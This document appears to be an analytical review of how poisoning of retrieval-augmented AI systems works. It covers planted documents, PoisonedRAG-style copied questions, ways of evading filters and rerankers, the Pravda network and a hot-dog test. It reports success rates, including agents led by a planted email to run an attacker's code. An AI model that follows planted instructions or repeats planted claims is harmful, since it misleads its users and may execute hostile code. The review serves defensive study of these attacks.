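In the broad attack, documents written for one question also came up for others, which cannot happen in a narrow attack. With latent semantic analysis on NFCorpus, a document aimed at the question reached the top ten 80.5% of the time, but at least one injected document, whatever its target, did so 96.6% of the time. Counting only the documents aimed at each question would therefore understate how often injected documents are retrieved.

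The experiment did not recalculate the corpus's word statistics after adding the injected documents. In a real system that does, 1,500 documents repeating the benchmark's questions would make the words in those questions more common and lower their weight. The broad attack might then do somewhat less damage than the table shows.

### One filter on several corpora

A filter's side effects also depend on the clean documents. Sung and colleagues tested a filter that rejects documents containing too many of the question's words, with rare words counting for more. At a threshold of 95%, it removed every document that copied the full question on both corpora. With no attack, it lowered search quality from 0.465 to 0.440 on SciFact, but from 0.267 to 0.134 on NFCorpus. NFCorpus questions contain only two or three usable words on average, so a relevant clean document will often include all of them.

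The filter worked poorly against documents that contained only four of the question's words. At the same threshold, these documents still reached the top ten for 78% of SciFact questions and 22% of NFCorpus ones. Lowering the threshold to 40% stopped nearly all of them but reduced search quality to below 0.1 on both corpora when there was no attack. No single threshold worked well for both.

The consistency score and the three-model vote that Mohanty and colleagues tested belong to TriShieldRAG, a three-layer defence. The first layer screens each document for suspicious patterns, including a copied question. The second ranks the retrieved documents by source, relevance and consistency, and the third is the vote. The table shows the ASR without a defence and with TriShieldRAG, for PoisonedRAG's documents both with and without the copied question.

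| Injected documents | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| With the question | 79% → 1% | 89% → 10% |
| Without the question | 56% → 62% | 86% → 85% |

The strong results against the original attack came almost entirely from the check for a copied question. A document containing the question scored exactly 0.5, the threshold for removal. Without the question, and with an ordinary title, all 500 injected documents in each of three corpora passed the first layer. With no defense, leaving out the question made the attack much less effective on Natural Questions but hardly affected it on HotpotQA, as Zou and colleagues also found.

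Once the injected documents passed the first layer, the other two gave no protection. Mohanty and colleagues attribute this to both layers judging the retrieved set as a whole. If the three models disagree, the system drops the least trusted documents and asks again. When injected documents dominate the set, the system is likely to drop the clean ones, which may be why the defence made the attack slightly more successful on Natural Questions.

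The test even gave the defence an advantage. The second layer gave injected documents a lower source rating because the experiment had labelled them as poisoned, and a real attacker would not supply that label.

The corpus affects how quickly the second layer fails. When Mohanty and colleagues built sets in which four of five documents were injected, the most trusted document was an injected one for 63% of questions on HotpotQA, 32% on Natural Questions and 12% on MS MARCO. MS MARCO's web passages shared the most wording, probably because short web texts contain many standard phrases. The researchers had expected these passages to be the most varied and so to support one another the least. They did not measure the ASR on MS MARCO, so it is unclear whether the shared wording would have protected the answers.

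### False alarms in a large corpus

CleanBase's false alarms on Natural Questions far outnumbered the injected documents, and the same would happen with a filter that made fewer errors. Suppose an attacker adds 1,000 documents to the 2,681,468 passages of Natural Questions, and a filter catches every one of them while wrongly flagging only 1% of the clean passages. It would flag about 26,815 clean passages, so the share of flagged documents that are injected would be

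1,000 / (1,000 + 26,815) ≈ 3.6%

More than 96% of the alarms would be false. At one minute per flagged document, a person would need about 464 hours, or nearly twelve working weeks, to find the injected ones.

In general, if a filter has recall r and false-positive rate f, and a share π of the corpus is injected, its precision is

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

When π is very small, the false-positive rate largely determines the result. In this example, for half of the flagged documents to be injected ones, the filter could wrongly flag only 0.037% of the clean passages, or about one in 2,700.

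The same filter would look excellent in a small, heavily poisoned corpus. In the SciFact test that targeted every question, 97% of the documents the filter flagged would be injected.

An operator could reduce false alarms by removing a document only if two filters flag it. If each filter wrongly flags 1% of clean documents and their errors are independent, both would flag only 0.01%. That would leave about 268 false alarms in the Natural Questions example and raise precision to 79%, assuming both filters still catch every injected document. But errors are often not independent. The library's tide table would probably have high perplexity and lie far from the other documents in Mahalanobis distance, so both filters might flag it. An attacker would also need to evade only one filter.

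## Planted documents on the live web and in shared knowledge bases

The filters described so far inspect documents already in the corpus, and in most experiments the researchers put the poisoned documents there themselves. A real attacker has to find a website or shared folder that will accept the document, keep it there until the system indexes it, and get it ranked above other documents on the subject. Many deployed systems also cite their sources, so a reader may notice that an answer came from a personal blog.

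Each of these steps can lower the success rate below that of laboratory tests, where every planted passage is in effect already indexed. Korn's plain false passage, for example, succeeded on about a third of questions when it was already in the corpus. If only half of such passages stayed online long enough for the system to index them, the rate would fall to about a sixth.

### What the attacker has to know

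In black-box PoisonedRAG, the attacker has to know the exact question a user will type. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) keeps that assumption and lets the attacker query the system's embedding model through its public interface. The attack in *The RAG Paradox* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2025) needs neither the question nor the retriever. The attacker decides where to publish by looking at the sources that many systems list beneath their answers. In *MIRAGE*, the attacker also lacks both the question and the retriever, and guesses what people might ask.

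| Attack | Exact question | Retriever or reranker | Clean documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | Needed | Retriever's parameters | Not needed |
| Chang and colleagues | Needed | Access to the embedding model | Not needed |
| Yang and colleagues, stronger version | Needed | Reranker's parameters | Not needed |
| Choi and colleagues | Not needed | Not needed | Public documents from the sources that the system cites |
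| *MIRAGE* | Guessed | Not needed | The document to contradict |

Choi and colleagues rate their attack as needing no knowledge of the questions or the corpus, while *MIRAGE* rates the same attack as needing knowledge of both. The disagreement about the corpus is mostly about definitions, because the attacker never sees the corpus but rewrites public documents that are probably in it. *MIRAGE*'s rating on the questions is harder to explain, since the main version of the attack doesn't target a particular question.

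The attacker in *MIRAGE* also knows some of the corpus, since each trial starts from a clean document in it and produces a false counterpart. An attacker can get a published medical guideline much more easily than a company's private files.

### Whether the retriever finds planted text

Chang and colleagues tested 11 public corpora with 100 questions each, adding one document per question. Each document contained an instruction to give a fixed answer whatever the question. The instruction alone never reached the top five search results on any corpus. When combined with a short string of words optimised for the embedding model, it reached the top five nearly every time on most corpora, and usually more than 80% of the time on the two most resistant, MS MARCO and ArguAna.

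A retriever can find ordinary planted text. Korn's false passage contained no optimised text, but it was about the subject of the question, and the retriever usually found it. The instruction in the first result, which wasn't optimised either, had nothing to do with the questions, so a working retriever should ignore it.

The attack failed more often where the clean documents matched the question well. On MS MARCO, the fifth-best clean document's similarity to the question was about 0.82 when the attack failed and 0.75 when it succeeded. Corpus size showed no such pattern, but its effect is hard to isolate because the 11 corpora also differ in subject and style.

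An attacker who does not know the embedding model does much worse against some systems. In a test on the financial corpus FiQA, text built with any of seven other models reached the top five results of a system using OpenAI's model for at most 30% of questions. Text built with OpenAI's model reached the top five for 60% to 100% of questions in systems using six of the other seven models. Chang and colleagues did not test hybrid retrieval or rerankers.

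They did test an email archive, which resembles a shared knowledge base because outsiders can add to it by sending a message. An AI agent searched real emails from the energy company Enron to answer ten common questions. With GPT-4o, now an old model, the planted email reached the top five search results for every question but produced the attacker's answer only 2% to 16% of the time, depending on the version of the attack. Other goals were easier. When several agents worked together, the best version of the attack got them to run the attacker's code in 80% of trials.

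In the email test, agents also often reworded the user's question before searching, a difficulty that testing with a fixed list of questions does not capture. In one of the four single-agent tasks, an email that copied the original question reached GPT-4o's top five results only 56% of the time, though in the other three it always did.

### The cost of guessing the question

*MIRAGE* tests attacks in which the attacker has to anticipate the question. It runs 1,000 trials on each of three corpora: biomedical papers (BioASQ), financial reports (FinQA) and texts about news events (TiEBe). Each trial adds one document. In the easier test, the attacker targets one fact but does not know how users will ask about it. In the harder test, the document has to work for questions about any fact in the clean document it contradicts.

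The paper's attack success rates count only trials in which the retriever selected the planted document. This is clear because one comparison attack has a 65% success rate, although its documents reached the top five only 39% of the time. The table therefore multiplies the two rates to estimate overall success.

| Corpus and target | Document in top five | ASR once retrieved | Overall ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
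| BioASQ, one fact | 75.7% | 71% or 78% | 53% or 59% |
| FinQA, one fact | 99.7% | 95.8% | 96% |
| TiEBe, one fact | 100% | 74.8% | 75% |
| BioASQ, any fact | 40.2% | 46.8% | 19% |
| FinQA, any fact | 40.5% | 42.7% | 17% |
| TiEBe, any fact | 89.7% | 17.5% | 16% |

The first row has two values because the paper gives both figures, with their labels swapped between two tables. The generator was GPT-4o mini.

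Attackers lose fairly little by not knowing a question's wording, but much more by not knowing which fact it will concern. In the harder test on the news corpus, the retriever still selected the planted document 90% of the time, but the document then seldom changed the answer. In the same test, an attack based on PoisonedRAG that used guessed questions in place of the real one succeeded overall about 8% of the time on BioASQ, 17% on FinQA and 12% on TiEBe. The more elaborate method therefore gained almost nothing on the financial reports.

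*MIRAGE* also reports that its documents are stealthy, meaning that a language model ranked them highly for fluency and coherence. The model compared them with documents from other attacks, so the ranking does not show how well they would blend in with clean documents.

### Invented people and rare frogs

Choi and colleagues began with offline tests in which they rewrote a growing share of a corpus to contain false statements and added the rewritten versions to the corpus. They didn't target particular questions, so the effect was spread across many of them. On HotpotQA, accuracy fell by nearly 21% with the Contriever retriever but only 2% to 4% with the other retrievers.

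The researchers then tried the method on ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine. They chose subjects that a language model would know little about, so it would have to search the web. Some were people they had invented and described on sites such as LinkedIn and Blogger. Others were rare species, including a Japanese frog. Both systems answered every question correctly at first. The researchers then published pages that contradicted the original ones.

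| Subject | System | Rate at which the system used planted pages | Correct answers, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | ChatGPT | 99% | 100% → 5% |
| Invented people | Perplexity | 99% | 100% → 35% |
| Rare species | ChatGPT | 20% | 100% → 85% |
| Rare species | Perplexity | 40% | 100% → 85% |

The researchers had written everything about the invented people, so the planted pages had no independent pages to compete with. A few genuine pages about the frog were enough to keep most answers correct.

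The planted pages were not very realistic. One began by stating where its subject had not been born, and another described the frog's anatomy in a string of awkward denials. Odd writing from an unknown source still succeeded, even though the researchers' question told each system to compare its sources and prefer reliable ones.

The test was small, with perhaps 20 questions per group, as the accuracy figures suggest by all being multiples of 5%. Answers scored as wrong were also not always false. In a printed example, Perplexity told the user that its sources disagreed about the shape of the frog's snout, which is a reasonable reply to conflicting evidence.

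### What a reranker removes

Deployed systems often rerank their search results, and many laboratory attacks were not designed to get past this step. Yang and colleagues measured how reranking affects such attacks, using 500 Natural Questions queries and Llama 3 8B as the generator. They tested two rerankers, MiniLM and ELECTRA, both trained only on harmless documents.

| Attack | ASR, no reranker | ASR, MiniLM | ASR, ELECTRA |
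|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to the model | 67.2% | 2.4% | 4.6% |
| CorruptRAG-AS | 85.8% | 3.0% | 7.0% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 85.0% | 27.2% | 27.4% |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 72.6% | 34.8% | 31.6% |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | 44.2% | 15.8% | 21.0% |
| Plain disinformation | 37.0% | 27.6% | 30.2% |

The rerankers also raised accuracy without an attack, from 33.4% to 37.4% and 41.4%, so an operator would have a reason to use one even if nobody were attacking the system.

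The smallest drop was for plain disinformation, presumably a false passage without a copied question. With ELECTRA, black-box PoisonedRAG barely outperformed plain disinformation. The reranker removed most of the benefit of copying the question but left much of the effect of a coherent false passage. Yang and colleagues explain that a reranker processes the question and the document together, so it can detect a question inserted into unrelated text, but it does not check whether the passage is true.

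Part of the drop may come from an extra step before reranking, in which the researchers add the user's question to every candidate document. This removes the advantage of a document that already contains the question. An ordinary reranker without this step might let more planted documents through.

Wording affects a reranker more than it affects a retriever that compares only embeddings. Yang and colleagues' attack uses coherent, confident prose and changes about 1% of the text to raise its rank. It did better than the earlier attacks both with and without a reranker. The stronger version requires the reranker's parameters, which an attacker may have if the operator uses a public model.

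### Using the reliability of sources

A reranker judges relevance. A web search engine also considers whether a site is trustworthy, and *ReliabilityRAG* uses this information when documents contradict one another. It works in four steps:

1. The language model answers the question from each retrieved document separately, and the system drops documents that give no answer.
2. A second model marks every pair of answers that contradict each other.
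3. The system finds the largest group of documents with no contradictions. If two groups are equally large, it takes the one with the higher-ranked documents.
4. The language model answers from that group alone.

Suppose that two genuine pages give 1874 as the opening year of the Marrow Point lighthouse and two planted pages give 1902. Because the groups are the same size, the answer is the year given by whichever group ranks first and second.

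The next table shows accuracy on Natural Questions with GPT-4o mini and ten retrieved documents, one of which contained an instruction from the attacker.

| System | No attack | Planted document ranked first | Planted document ranked tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66.6% | 31.2% | 41.0% |
| RobustRAG, keywords | 60.4% | 57.6% | 59.4% |
| *ReliabilityRAG* | 66.0% | 59.6% | 65.4% |

The defence reduced accuracy almost not at all when there was no attack, and it worked best when the planted document was ranked low. Its main guarantee applies only if the attacker controls no more than a fifth of the retrieved documents and the second model rarely makes errors in identifying contradictions.

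Checking every possible group becomes too slow with many documents, so a second version takes 20 small samples of two documents each and compares the answers they produce. The chance of drawing a document falls by 10% with each step down the ranking. For document i of 50,

w(i) = 0.9^(i−1) / (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁴⁹)

This gives the first document about a 10% chance on each of the 40 draws and the last about 0.06%. The first is almost certain to appear in at least one sample, while the last has about a 2% chance of appearing in any. In the test with GPT-4o mini, accuracy was 68.6% without an attack. It was the same when the planted document was last, but fell to 60.8% when it was first.

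These benefits depend on what the ranking measures. When a system searches a private corpus only by embedding similarity, a high rank means that the text resembles the question. An attacker can easily achieve this by copying the question, so treating rank as a sign of reliability would favour the attacker. A web ranking is harder to manipulate because it also reflects a site's standing, but on an obscure subject the first result may be the only page that exists.

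### The Pravda network

The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that publish pro-Kremlin stories. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reports that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, mainly to influence AI systems rather than human readers. The report describes an audit by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, which tested ten chatbots on false claims from the network. The chatbots repeated the claims in about 33% of their answers. According to the AI Incident Database, they refuted the claims 48% of the time and gave no answer 18% of the time.

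*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in Harvard's *Misinformation Review*, disputes what these figures mean. It proposes that chatbots cite such sites mainly because of data voids, subjects on which few reliable pages exist. On 22 April 2025, the researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. They ran four separate sessions of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern, collecting 416 answers.

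Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. All 34 were answers to the ten questions about narrow claims, five of which the researchers had taken from the NewsGuard audit. None of the 96 answers to the three questions about widely debunked claims cited a Pravda site.

This pattern fits the explanation, but five of the narrow questions also closely followed the details of particular Pravda stories, which made those stories unusually good matches for the search. The study cannot separate the effect of a close match from that of weak competition.

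Nearly all the citations came from Copilot, which answered only 80 of the narrow questions, so it cited a Pravda site in roughly two-fifths of those answers, much more than the overall 8%. Most of the false answers came from Gemini, whose rate of 13.5% in each city works out at 14 of the 21. Only four answers used a Pravda page to support a false claim, so most of the false answers had no visible link to the network, and most of the Pravda citations did not lead to a false answer.

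The two explanations are compatible. Riddle, an online publication about Russia, argues that propaganda works best on obscure subjects until somebody rebuts it. An attacker can also create the void by inventing a story, since no reliable page will discuss an event that never happened. The Decoder reports a test in which six of ten chatbots repeated as fact a story the network had invented about the speaker of Moldova's parliament.

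The sites were conspicuous to anyone who follows disinformation. Thirty answers cited them without endorsing the claim. Two-thirds of these warned that the claim was unverified or linked it to known disinformation, and the other third presented the sites as one side among conflicting reports. A chatbot can therefore retrieve a page that doesn't look trustworthy and may still lend it some credibility.

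### Why audit rates differ

The rate of false answers an audit reports depends heavily on how the auditors phrase their questions. In April 2026, NewsGuard tested the French chatbot Le Chat with 30 prompts in French. Le Chat repeated false information in 1 of 10 replies to neutral questions, 7 of 10 replies to leading questions and 9 of 10 replies to prompts that imitated someone trying to spread the claim. The overall rate was 57%, because each style made up a third of the test. If nine in ten real questions were neutral and the rest were split evenly between the other two styles, the same results would give a rate of 17%. Both figures are rough because the test used only ten prompts of each style.

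The studies also cover different material. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found a rate of more than 28% for 11 chatbots in January 2026, but it covered false claims in the news generally, not just those of the Pravda network. Riddle reports that a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) found pro-Kremlin narratives or links to relevant sources in 18% of replies. ISD counted official and state-controlled outlets such as RT and Sputnik as well as less obvious ones, so its figure does not measure how often deception succeeded.

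According to Euronews (2026), Policy Genome asked six chatbots seven questions about Russian disinformation and found that the language of the question affected how likely the answer was to contain propaganda. This may be because some languages have fewer reliable pages on a subject, but seven questions are too few to establish that.

### A hot-dog contest

The BBC reporter Thomas Germain tested the same weakness with a harmless claim. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* describes how he took about 20 minutes to publish a page on a personal website about which technology journalists are best at eating hot dogs. Google's data showed practically no searches for the subject, so the page had almost no competition.

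Less than 24 hours later, ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews were repeating the claim, according to Futurism. Claude did not repeat it. Some replies noted that the page might be a joke. Germain then added a sentence saying it was not satire, which seemed to help.

The page made a ridiculous claim in its author's favour and was on the author's own site, so a person who opened it would probably have doubted it at once. It succeeded without a disguised source or text that blended in, because there were almost no other texts on the subject. The result is therefore weak evidence about questions that many established sites already answer.

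Google later changed its spam policy to mention attempts to manipulate AI-generated answers. eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* reports that Google called this a clarification of rules it already enforced. The rule lets Google penalise a site for trying to manipulate answers, however natural its text is, but Google still has to find the page.

### Controls that do not depend on the text

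An operator can also control how documents enter the corpus and track where they came from. The attack studies above do not test these controls, so the argument for them is based mainly on how they work.

A **provenance record** lists who added each document, when, by what route and what later changed. It cannot show that a document is false, but if the library learns that a volunteer's account added the page dating the lighthouse to 1902, staff can use the record to check everything else from that account without searching the whole collection. The record has to trace material to its origin because a publisher can easily move it to a new address. The Decoder reports that after Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites in March 2025, it began citing the network's posts on the Russian social media platform VK.

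Reviewing documents as they arrive avoids much of the false-alarm problem of searching a large corpus. If the library receives 40 new documents a week and each takes ten minutes to check, the review takes less than seven hours a week. The reviewer has to compare a document's claims with an independent source, such as the keeper's logbook, because reading the text is not enough. The Wikipedia editors in Qian's test would have let most of the SilentRetrieval passages through.

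An operator can restrict who may add documents and how many each person may add. Limiting the number per person matters because defences such as RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG fail when planted documents outnumber the useful clean ones. If the system accepts only one document per contributor in a retrieved set of five, an attacker needs three accounts to gain a majority. On the web, a limit of one page per site would do little against a network of 150 sites unless the operator knew the sites were connected. The AI Incident Database cites a finding by Viginum, a French government agency, that a single company in Crimea manages the Pravda network. Access limits also do not stop a trusted employee or someone who has taken over that employee's account.

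*Sweeping Promptable Spoofs under the DirtyRAG* argues that a simple freeze on new data can defeat attacks that depend on a known question. If an attacker has to see the question, write a document and insert it before the system answers, delaying indexing by even an hour is enough to stop the attack. However, many questions are predictable, such as when a particular lighthouse opened. An attacker who expects people to still be asking this next month can plant a document now and wait for it to be indexed.

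Against such an attacker, a delay helps only if someone checks the document in the meantime. A week's wait would give Wikipedia's editors time to remove a false entry, but it would only have postponed the effect of Germain's page, which nobody had a reason to inspect. The wait would also hold back genuine news and the archivist's corrected date for the lighthouse. An operator can exempt trusted contributors from the delay, but their accounts then become more valuable to an attacker.
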